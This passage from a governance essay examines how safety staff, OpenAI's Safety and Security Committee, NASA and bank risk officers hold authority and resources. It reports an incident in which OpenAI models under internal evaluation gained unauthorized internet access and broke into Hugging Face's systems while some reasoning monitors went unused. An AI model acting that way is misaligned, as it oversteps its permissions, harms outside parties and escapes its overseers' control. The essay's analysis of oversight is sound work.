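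The dismissals can discourage other employees from raising concerns even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher would lose $2 million in unvested shares if OpenAI dismissed her. If she puts the risk of dismissal for raising a concern at 1%, her expected loss from speaking up is $20,000. If the news from October raises her estimate to 5%, the expected loss is $100,000, and most of the benefit of a safer model would go to other people. OpenAI could reduce this effect by explaining what the three did, so that other staff know what to avoid when they raise concerns.

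California's law against retaliation probably doesn't protect an employee who warns a private safety group, because it covers only warnings to public authorities and to people inside the company. An employee may go to such a group because it understands the technical problem faster than a state official would.

### David Robinson's complaint about culture

Two days after the dismissals became public, David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny, which quotes the essay via TechCrunch, reports that he wanted AI companies to operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He wrote that in three and a half years he "never encountered a colleague who had experience making airplanes fly safely" or running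 a reactor.

Robinson blames OpenAI's culture, but Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as calling his colleagues smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices". He thought about staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had time to consider such changes.

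On this account, safety staff lose influence long before anyone overrules them, and more authority would help only if they also had time to use it. A head of safety could report directly to Altman, attend every launch meeting and hold a veto, yet spend each week on the next release and never ask whether the company should test models differently.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He also listed better security in testing environments, more work with outside evaluators and earlier detection of worrying behaviour. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra less than a week before the essay appeared, which gives some weight to the first part of his reply. But that part doesn't fully answer Robinson's objection to trial and error, because a company that withholds a finished model over its test results is still reacting to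 a problem after it appears.

Robinson had a good view of launches because he had to assemble the evidence for each report. It is less clear how much he saw of the decisions, which the executives made. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, which his critics may hold against him, but that has little bearing on whether OpenAI employs anyone from aviation. OpenAI could easily refute his claim about that if it were false, and Pusateri did not dispute it in the statement.

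Robinson also concludes that stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside the company, so his emphasis on culture is not an argument against regulation. But he thinks a law that requires a review will achieve little if the staff who carry it out have no time to think.

### Bengio's call to leave, and the case for staying

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He argued that safety work inside the labs is not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of releasing the next model. He admitted that he had spent years believing what he needed to believe to keep doing research he loved, and said he suspected others were doing the same.

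Bengio grants that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in people following his advice, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that builds AI intended to be safe by design, and he wants people to join it or groups like it. That interest doesn't make his argument wrong. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, so at least some of the people who follow his advice would have somewhere else to work.

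Benton (2026) made a similar move, from Anthropic's safety team to the evaluator METR, and explains it in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. He thinks that competition pushes every leading lab to invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face breach partly by luck. At METR he will have more freedom to criticise but less influence over any single launch.

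In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave or complain, and that those who care most are often the first to leave, which removes the people who would have complained most effectively. He also observed that the threat of leaving makes complaints more powerful, as OpenAI's employees showed in November 2023. But safety staff are too few to leave a lab without most of its workforce, and each of them can carry out the threat only once.

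Some jobs also exist only inside a lab. Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, where he came to lead a team studying the risks of very powerful AI. He left to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). An outsider can criticise Claude's character but can't write the document that Anthropic trains it on. A researcher about to join a lab's safety team argued in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* that insiders learn how companies build and release models, including the internal politics, and can therefore choose more useful research.

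In November, *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarised an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. Some wanted to keep such models inside the company, and others doubted whether the labs should train new ones at all. Had all these employees followed Bengio's advice in October, none would have been left to argue for these views inside the labs. Six days after the Axios report, Anthropic postponed its next model by six weeks. No public evidence shows that the internal debate caused the delay, but the employees were in a position to try to influence the decision.

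Whether a researcher should leave therefore depends a lot on her standing. If she attends launch meetings and has changed a decision in the past year, she has a good reason to stay, though she should be wary of the motivated reasoning that Bengio describes. Someone whose reports go unanswered, and whose name helps the company recruit, could probably do more elsewhere. However, an employee may need years to find out which position she is in.

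### What studies of ethics and safety staff found

In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues studied similar problems by interviewing 26 practitioners who worked on the fairness and social effects of AI in industry. The researchers found that companies mostly reacted to outside pressure, such as bad publicity, and seldom rewarded this work in performance reviews. At their workshop on what should change, participants stressed the importance of being able to veto an AI system.

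In 2023 Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed about 25 technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. The workers described three obstacles: their companies organised work around launches, managers wanted numerical measures, which are rarely available for ethical problems, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on for influence. Because they had little formal authority, they had to persuade one product team at a time, at the personal risk of being seen as obstructive. This risk was greatest for workers from marginalised backgrounds.

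David Gray Widder and colleagues looked beyond ethics specialists in *It's about power*, also from 2023. They surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns in software engineering, which ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether their industry should exist. Respondents had little difficulty recognising a problem, but personal insecurity and their employers' incentives limited what they could do about it. Even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns. The researchers concluded that training people to spot ethical issues does little unless they also gain the power to act, perhaps collectively.

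All three studies had small samples, and workers with a grievance may have been more likely to take part. None focused on safety staff at the labs discussed here, who are often better paid and harder to replace. Still, the findings closely match several cases at OpenAI. The testers who disliked the GPT-4o update in April 2025 had no metric to support them, and OpenAI's safety researchers have had to rebuild their working relationships after each reorganisation.

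The more recent interviews come from journalists. Besides the Axios report, New York Magazine published conversations with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October 2026. The Chinese business site Huxiu summarized them in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) ("Why are top AI researchers deserting their companies?"). Some of the eight feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better from outside. According to Huxiu, they knew about the technology's dangers when they joined but later lost trust in the companies' leaders. Staff described leaders who listened carefully, promised to change and then did nothing.

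### How far to trust people who left

Former employees can report things that no outsider could observe, such as what an executive told them in a meeting or how long a test took. These accounts are most useful when they are specific enough for someone else to confirm or deny. Leike's complaint about compute became much stronger evidence once others who had worked with his team gave similar accounts. Robinson's claim about aviation experts is also specific enough to check, whereas two honest colleagues could disagree about whether "the culture is broken".

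Accounts by employees who resigned are a poor guide to how common a problem is, because satisfied employees rarely resign and write about their experience. Platformer wrote in 2024 that most OpenAI employees seemed happy with the new leadership and many people still wanted to work there.

This can mislead. Suppose two labs each have 200 safety staff. At Lab A, 20 of them think the leaders ignore safety advice, and at Lab B, 80 do. In a given year at each lab, a quarter of the staff who think this leave and speak publicly, and one in sixty of the others do.

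| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Unhappy staff | 20 | 80 |
| Unhappy staff who leave and speak | 5 | 20 |
| Other staff who leave and speak | 3 | 2 |
| Share of public accounts that are critical | 63% | 91% |

Most public accounts from both labs are critical, even though 90% of Lab A's safety staff have no such complaint. The number of critics is more informative than their share of the accounts, because Lab B has four times as many critics as Lab A and four times as many unhappy staff. But if Lab B's exit agreements silenced three-quarters of its critics, only five would speak, and it would look no worse than Lab A. OpenAI's old threat to take back vested equity therefore made the evidence less reliable, as well as harming employees. Until 2024, outsiders could not know whether former staff were silent because they were satisfied.

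Former employees also know only what they saw or were told. A researcher whose warning led to no change may not have heard that the board discussed it, or that an executive had a good reason to reject it. Their knowledge goes out of date too, so someone who left in 2024 can't testify about how OpenAI treated GPT-6.1 Astra two years later.

When current employees confirm a former employee's account, their support is valuable because they have different reasons to shade the truth. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on making models more capable, left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives. According to Fortune (2026), two current employees publicly supported parts of his account. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10% and said the company did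 not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. These admissions were awkward for his employer, so they deserve considerable weight. But Hubinger was confirming how dangerous the technology is, and in the remarks Fortune quoted, he did not discuss what happens at Anthropic when someone on his team objects to a launch.

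## Authority without resources: OpenAI's committee, NASA and banks

Most of the employees in these accounts knew about a problem but lacked the power to act on it. A board committee, by contrast, may be able to stop any launch but have nobody to tell it which ones to worry about. Among AI labs, the main example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). NASA and large banks have had related problems for decades, and outsiders have studied those cases much more closely.

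### What the committee has to work with

The lawyer Tyler Whitmer discussed the SSC in *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, a few days after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The committee's four members were part-time volunteers, and it had no permanent staff. Whitmer thought the four might well be a good team, but he also thought that leaving the whole job to volunteer directors would be "a big failure mode".

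Ten months later, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. Whitmer co-wrote it, so it isn't an independent second opinion, but some of its evidence comes from OpenAI's witnesses in the Musk trial. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, confirmed that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. The hires it announced were for grantmaking and general operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, indicated that the nonprofit had no staff working on AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

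The committee may have more help than outsiders can see. Under the agreements with the attorneys general, the company must give the nonprofit personnel and resources free of charge, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract that sets out this support. OpenAI employees may be preparing papers for the committee, but employees on loan are in a difficult position because they will later return to working for the managers whose decisions they examined.

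If each of the four members spends five hours a week on the committee, together they have 20 hours to oversee about 200 safety staff, who work a total of about 8,000 hours a week. That is enough time to read summaries and ask questions, but not to run a test or read enough raw results to notice when something is missing from a summary.

The committee's members also get most of their information from the company they oversee. OpenAI's staff test the models and write the reports. Kolter may observe the company's board meetings, but its directors depend on management for information too. A committee in this position could easily become the uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, although the SSC has partly resisted this by asking for more data before launches.

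Asking for more data works well for a launch, which has a date and comes with a report for the committee to review. An internal test may have neither. If nobody tells the committee that a test is planned, or that an earlier one went wrong, it has no reason to ask for more data.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation. The breach is the most serious test so far of whether the committee learns of such incidents. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible, so no launch review would have brought the breach to the committee's attention.

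OpenAI had several warnings before Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that a model was gaining internet access it wasn't supposed to have. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July and made some repairs, and the tests then resumed. The leaders who handled that incident did not appreciate what the team had seen in May. OpenAI connected the breach to its own models four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

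OpenAI also did not run some of its monitoring on these evaluations. It had invested heavily in systems that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, and it used them on many training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI later calculated that the current version of these systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

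Nobody has said publicly what the SSC knew about any of this before July. It may have heard about the earlier warnings and accepted management's assurances, in which case it didn't use the information well. Or it may have heard nothing, which would mean the arrangements for informing it failed. More staff would help more with the second problem than with the first, which might require different directors.

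A better-staffed committee could not have stopped the break-in while it was happening, because it took place over a weekend. But about six weeks passed between the first warning and the breach. The gap in monitoring was a matter of policy, and finding it required no special computer skills. An assistant to the committee could have asked for a list of the company's riskiest internal tests and how each was monitored, and seen that the hacking evaluations were monitored less than the coding work.

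OpenAI's large safety staff didn't prevent the breach, and three more people might not have either. But those three would have reported to the committee, with no evaluation to finish or model to ship. Engineers running the tests have a practical reason to treat an odd result as a nuisance, while the committee's staff would have had a reason to ask what it meant. They would still have needed access to the records and enough technical knowledge to understand the answers.

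### What OpenAI has said about the committee's role

OpenAI involved the SSC in its response to the incident. In its 21 July disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was regularly briefing the committee on new restrictions in its research systems and their effects. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was carrying out a thorough review with external advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". In a 28 July update, OpenAI said it would go over the results with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group once the review was complete.

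These statements show that the committee was receiving information by late July, but not what its oversight consisted of, such as whether it could choose the investigators, question employees without managers present, or reject the findings. A thorough review should also establish whether the SSC itself had heard the earlier warnings, which the committee could not judge independently.

OpenAI's long public account of 26 August does not mention the SSC. METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation the same day, but they studied why the models had behaved as they did, not how the board supervised the company.

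The August account describes a change in who can stop a test. OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can halt a run, and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This gives the power to stop a test to people who have relevant information that no board committee could have in time. The committee's job is then to check that the rule covers every dangerous test and that responders follow it even when a pause is expensive.

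OpenAI promised the attorneys general a report on its mission at least once a year, and the first would be a natural place to explain what the committee knew. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose how the SSC learned of the incidents, what it did about them, and how much money, staff and access to OpenAI's technology it has. The first report was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring. None had appeared by September, and OpenAI does not seem to have published one by early December.

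Investigators may get answers sooner than the public. OpenAI Report Card, a critical website that reviewed the first year of the agreement, notes that California's attorney general is investigating the incident and that the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. The site blames the breach partly on the dissolution of the preparedness team, which it places just before the incident. But even the disputed report that Constantin described dates the change to the end of July, after OpenAI had disclosed the breach.

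### A new member and three former employees

On 9 September the committee gained a member, Paul Christiano, who could understand a technical report without much help. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the current name of OpenAI's nonprofit. Because he sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, his appointment satisfied one of the attorneys general's conditions about six weeks before the deadline.

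Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within three years at 15%. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He therefore has a strong reason to look for missing tests, and he has the expertise to spot them. But he is presumably part-time like the others, and on the assumption above he would add five hours a week. His expertise can help him ask better questions about the evidence he sees, but he may still not know what other evidence exists.

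Christiano also wrote that the rest of the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That standard is demanding for his own committee, whose two formal delays became public only because Elon Musk sued OpenAI and a lawyer asked Kolter about them.

The committee has no staff of its own, so it depends on employees who are willing to tell it things. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around the end of September addressed their reply to the SSC, among others. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that they did not leak to the press and believe they acted within their jobs. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. They wrote that the company had been developing its rules on outside contacts during the investigation, and that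 their dismissals had left colleagues afraid to speak.

This account is one side of a dispute in which OpenAI says the three broke its policies. According to it, Balesni had been discussing his work on keeping models' reasoning readable with board members and senior executives, so at least some directors were talking directly to a safety researcher and not only to his managers. An informal channel like this can be very good while it lasts, but the committee lost this one when the company dismissed him. The company could not have dismissed a permanent staff member who worked for the nonprofit.

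### NASA and the loss of Columbia

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit to assess the damage, but shuttle managers did not pursue the requests. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, published that August, blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. It found that the agency had failed to correct a problem the Rogers Commission had identified after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. The commission had recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but seventeen years later the Columbia board found that its head handled policy, advice, coordination and budgets, and did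 not direct the safety work itself.

The safety staff who checked the shuttle depended largely on the shuttle programme for their funding and lacked the means to do their own detailed analyses. In the board's view, this left them poorly placed at meetings, where they could either approve the programme's analysis or argue against people who nearly always had more information and more engineers. During Columbia's last flight, safety representatives attended the meetings where managers discussed the foam, but they went along with the analysis without independently challenging it.

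The board recommended giving the headquarters safety office direct line authority over the shuttle's whole safety organisation, along with its own resources. It also recommended that NASA create a separate technical authority, which alone could grant exceptions to technical requirements. This authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

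More authority or more engineers would have been a weak fix without the other. A safety office with authority but no engineers would have had to rely on the programme's calculations about the foam. If it had engineers but no authority, they might have calculated that the wing was in danger, but managers could have set the result aside. NASA's safety staff had too little of both, so the accident can't show which shortage mattered more. It does show how a safety office that looks independent on an organisation chart can come to depend on the people it checks.

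### What NASA did next

NASA set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in 2003 and funded it separately from the programmes it examined. The centre's engineers run their own tests and analyses, so a programme manager no longer has the only set of calculations. In 2005 the agency gave its chief engineer independent technical authority, exercised through designated engineers outside the programmes' chain of command. It soon divided this authority among engineering, safety and health officials, many of them at its field centres.

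A disagreement in June 2006 tested the new system. Foam had come off the tank again during the first flight after Columbia, and NASA was preparing for the second flight. At the readiness review, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recorded a "no-go" because more foam could damage the shuttle. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor accepted his decision, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was too damaged to return. Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely.

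The successful flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since even risky launches usually succeed. But in contrast to 2003, two senior officials had studied the danger, objected formally, and given reasons that the public could read about before the launch. They had no veto, but Griffin had to take personal responsibility for overruling them. Outsiders could later judge his decision against a stated objection, which they can't do for most launches at AI labs.

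### How far the shuttle resembles a lab

NASA built few shuttles and flew them a few times a year. Its engineers could examine a wing and work out how much force it would withstand. AI labs release new models every few weeks, and their testers have much less theory to work with. NASA also had no competitor about to launch a shuttle first, but its managers still felt schedule pressure because they had promised to complete a major stage of the space station by February 2004. Commercial competition probably makes such pressure worse, but the Columbia findings don't depend on it.

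The NASA comparison applies best to the committee's dependence on OpenAI, the company it oversees, for evidence and staff. OpenAI's nonprofit would correspond to NASA headquarters. Its stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion, and in March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. If the committee had 20 staff at an average cost of $1 million each, an invented figure, they would cost $20 million a year, or 2% of that $1 billion. The nonprofit can evidently afford to give the committee the independent funding that the Columbia board wanted for NASA's safety office.

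The nonprofit's independence would have limits, because most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares. Delaying an important model for long could shrink the endowment that pays the committee's staff. NASA headquarters had a milder version of this conflict, since Congress paid for both the safety office and the shuttle. The nonprofit could reduce the problem by setting aside several years of the staff's budget in cash, so that no one would lose their salary for opposing a model launch.

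The two investigations also differed in scale. The Columbia board had 13 members, a staff of more than 120, and help from about 400 NASA engineers. They held more than 200 formal interviews. The Hugging Face breach did not call for anything as large, since seven people died in the Columbia accident. But the SSC had no known staff of its own and was overseeing a review that OpenAI had organised, and the public has learned little about the people who supervised the tests.

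### Risk officers at banks

Shuttle accidents are too rare to analyze statistically, but hundreds of banks went through the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 with different ways of controlling risk. Many had a chief risk officer, whose job is to keep the bank's traders and lenders from taking risks that could ruin it.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli measured the strength of these arrangements at more than 70 of the largest listed US bank holding companies, using an index built from public filings. A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive, if the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and if the officer was paid well compared with the chief executive. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with experience in finance.

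Companies with a higher score before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average loss on a company's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

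The index combines measures of authority and resources. The officer's rank is closer to authority, while the committee's experience and the frequency of its meetings affect how much it knows. Pay reflects both, since a bank that pays its risk officer nearly as much as its chief executive is spending money and also signaling to traders that they should take the officer seriously. The study therefore supports giving a risk function both authority and resources, but it doesn't show which a lab should provide first.

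In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid compared the share returns and return on equity of 372 American banks during the crisis. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better results than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, had little connection with performance or were even associated with worse results. However, few banks had risk officers who reported to the board at the time, so the finding rests on a small group.

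### Whether strong risk officers make banks careful

A cautious bank may be more likely to appoint a powerful risk officer. In a hypothetical group of 100 banks, half are cautious and half are bold. In a crisis, 10% of the cautious banks and 40% of the bold ones fail, and risk officers have no effect. Powerful risk officers have been appointed at 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the bold ones.

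| | Cautious banks | Bold banks | Expected failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong risk officer | 40 | 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 16% |
| Weak or no risk officer | 10 | 40 | 1 + 16 = 17 | 34% |

The banks with strong officers fail less than half as often, even though the officers did nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with this by comparing each company with itself in other years, which removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture but not of one that changes. If a new chief executive strengthens the risk officer and also stops buying risky mortgages, the study's estimate of the officer's effect will tend to include some of the benefit of avoiding those mortgages. Aebi and colleagues looked at a single crisis, so they were even less able to separate the effect of a careful board from that of the reporting line it chose.

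The selection problem matters less to an outsider who only wants to predict which bank will be careful, because a strong risk officer could be a useful signal of caution even if the officer never prevented a bad loan. A government considering whether to make every bank appoint one has much more reason to worry about the selection problem, since a bold bank forced to appoint an officer may take just as much risk as before.

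After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required US bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. René Stulz and colleagues found in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2021) that establishing one did not reduce a bank's risk on average. In their theory, a committee can still be useful because it helps a bank take the amount of risk that suits its shareholders, which may be more than it took before. But the result weakens the case that creating a body with the right title makes a firm safer.

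*The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, followed 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new and complex derivatives that later caused trouble. The paper suggests that risk officers often saw their job as raising returns through calculated risks, and that other managers policed themselves less once they had an expert to do it for them. Selection could bias this result too, making risk officers look worse than they are, if banks hired them because they already planned to trade more derivatives.

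Expertise on the board also doesn't guarantee caution. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson found that American banks whose independent directors knew more about finance took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it. Those directors may well have understood the risks and thought them worth taking for the shareholders.

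These studies suggest that a strong risk officer with a route to the board is associated with better results in a crisis, but that the appointment alone does little. The effect depends on what the officer is trying to achieve. The studies disagree, perhaps partly because Pernell and colleagues looked at whether a bank had a risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing the officer and the committee had.

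### How far banks resemble labs

The numbers from these studies don't transfer to AI labs. Banks report bad loans every quarter and markets price their shares every day, so researchers can compare hundreds of them on the same measures. There are only a handful of leading labs. Their worst possible accidents haven't happened, and there is no agreed measure of how close any lab has come to one.

Banks and AI labs also have different incentives. A bank's risk officer protects the bank, which loses money when its loans go bad. Much of the harm from an AI model would fall on people with no connection to the lab, and Hugging Face's customers could have been among them. A lab that protected its shareholders perfectly might still take more risk than the public would accept. This is a reason to expect less from a risk officer whom a lab appoints voluntarily, and it makes the mission requirement in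 OpenAI's agreements more valuable.

The evidence on expertise needs adjusting for the same reason. Directors with a background in finance may have encouraged banks to take profitable risks, and a director who had spent a career selling software might do the same at a lab. Christiano, by contrast, has spent years studying how AI could go wrong. The bank studies are a reason to ask what kind of expert a lab puts on its committee, but not to doubt that he would be cautious.

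The reporting line is the easiest part for a lab to copy. OpenAI could have its head of safety report to the SSC as well as to management, and require the committee's consent before anyone dismissed or demoted her. This would cost almost nothing and give the committee a regular source of information who did not depend entirely on management. Aebi and colleagues' result is modest evidence for this arrangement. It would not replace independent staff, because the head of safety would still be describing her own department's work.

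Bank regulators also do their own checks rather than leaving them to the bank's board. Their examiners work inside the largest American banks all year and can ask for records and question employees. No government has examiners like that at OpenAI. According to 80,000 Hours, the attorneys general who secured the SSC's powers are entitled to meet the company's senior staff four times a year and the nonprofit's board twice.

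## How outsiders could measure decision authority

A bank examiner can ask who approved a risky loan and read the file, but outsiders judging an AI lab usually have only its published policies and whatever its staff later tell a court or a reporter. A lab could give outsiders much more information by recording a few facts about every launch and letting someone outside the company check the records.

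### Facts a lab could record

| Measure | Who could verify it | How a lab could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs the release decision | An auditor or regulator who sees the signed document | Have a safety officer sign after the chief executive has decided |
| Who can override that person | Anyone with access to the charter or contract | Leave the scope of the power vague |
| Objections and their outcomes | An auditor who reads the log and interviews staff in private | Discourage written objections, or log trivial ones and grant them |
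| Days between final test results and launch | Outside testers, who know when they had the model | Test an early version and change it afterwards |
| Exceptions to review | An auditor who compares launches with reviews | Call a new model a minor update or an experiment |
| Reporting lines | Current and former staff | Keep the chart but decide in meetings that safety staff don't attend |
| Protection against dismissal | Employees, who have copies of their contracts | Close the team or reassign the objector |

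Labs already differ in how clearly they name who decides. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Meta's April 2026 framework requires approval from its Chief AI Officer, whereas the 2025 version did not name the decision-makers. Google DeepMind's framework from the same month mentions only "the appropriate governance function". Naming the decision-maker is useful because a reporter or a court can later ask that person what they knew.

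Outsiders can find it hard to assess a power to override even when they know who holds it. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't said how it interprets "safety and security", the phrase that limits what the SSC may control, or published the contract behind the committee's powers. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, reads the phrase broadly enough to include effects on users' mental health. But if OpenAI classed a change to a chatbot's personality as a product decision, the contract would determine whether the committee could stop it.

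The log of objections would be the most informative record and the easiest to corrupt. If a tester finds that a model will guide a novice through breaking into a hospital's network, the entry should give the date, how serious the problem is, who decided what to do, and why. A lab where people object freely would look worse on this record than one where people are afraid to. An auditor could correct for this by interviewing a random sample of testers about concerns they never wrote down.

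Testing time also needs a careful definition. The Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest period any outside tester had continuous access to a model before release, and two reported more than two weeks. If five testers had 21, 5, 5, 4 and 3 days, the longest period would be 21 days, but the median would be 5. Google DeepMind also told the institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing, and hadn't mentioned them in the summary it published with the model. A lab could show whether a model file changed after testing by recording its digital fingerprint at the final test and at launch, since even a tiny change would produce a different fingerprint.

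To find exceptions, an auditor needs a complete list of models, including those that only employees use. Each exemption should be in writing and name the person who granted it. Mira Murati had to ask a colleague whether the legal department had really exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review. If exemptions had required a signature, she could have checked for one.

Reporting lines change too quickly for an annual survey to track. In its answers for the Index, OpenAI named Johannes Heidecke and Mia Glaese as the leaders of its technical safety research. The institute published those answers in July 2026, the same month Heidecke's departure became known and Glaese took charge of all the safety teams.

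A lab could report how many safety staff who objected to a launch lost their jobs or moved teams within a year, and the same figure for staff who didn't object. Written protections are less informative. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy when the Index stopped collecting evidence in June, and even the best policies scored at or near zero on standards for investigating a complaint. Meta's written policy was reasonable, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

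### Two delays out of how many?

The SSC is an example of how little outsiders can learn from a single number. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reported that Kolter wouldn't say whether the committee had ever halted or mitigated a release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien that OpenAI's new commitments might matter a great deal or might "just be the words on paper". Six months later, Kolter testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice.

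From that, outsiders could tell whether the committee had ever used its power, but not how often it did so when it had the chance. OpenAI hasn't published how many launches the committee reviewed or how many objections it heard. Kolter also said that requests for more data had delayed models "many other times", so the number of delays depends on what counts as a delay. The table uses invented figures for the missing numbers.

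| Launches reviewed | Share delayed, counting the 2 formal requests | Share delayed, adding 10 informal delays |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 60% |
| 60 | 3% | 20% |

The same two requests could therefore come from a committee that almost never intervenes or from one that delays most of what it reviews. The number of serious objections the committee heard matters just as much. With one delay request per objection, it acted on every objection if it heard two, and on 5% of them if it heard 40.

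A complete count would still be a poor way to rank labs, because the numbers are small. If one lab delayed two of 20 launches and another delayed four of 20, the standard 95% confidence intervals for their underlying rates would be about 1% to 32% and 6% to 44%. These overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. And if regulators or investors began to reward delays, a lab could easily create them by setting launch dates it never expected to meet. Outsiders would learn more from a short account of each delay, covering what the testers found, how long the delay lasted and who wanted to launch anyway.

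Not For Private Gain marks OpenAI as "Compliant" with the promise that the SSC may require mitigations or halt a release, citing Kolter's testimony. The rating is fair as a judgement of whether the committee has that power, but it doesn't show whether two delays were enough.

The committee has good reasons to keep some details secret, such as how to get past a model's safeguards. The total number of delays is much less sensitive, and OpenAI could probably publish it along with the number of launches reviewed without helping competitors.

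### Counting safety staff and safety spending

Labs disclose very little about their safety budgets, although money and staff can be counted and should be easier to measure than decision authority. The Future of Life Institute asked companies roughly how many full-time technical staff worked on their safety teams. It told them to count each person once and to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta also named teams, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer with no published safety framework, gave a number, "10+".

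The large labs may have withheld totals partly because any total depends on who counts as safety staff. Suppose a lab has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 30 study alignment, 50 evaluate dangerous capabilities, 70 build filters and other safeguards, 150 train models to be both more helpful and less harmful, and 100 protect the company's computers.

| Who counts as safety staff | Number | Share of technical staff |
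|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 30 | 3% |
| Adding evaluators | 80 | 8% |
| Adding safeguards staff | 150 | 15% |
| Adding staff who train model behaviour | 300 | 30% |
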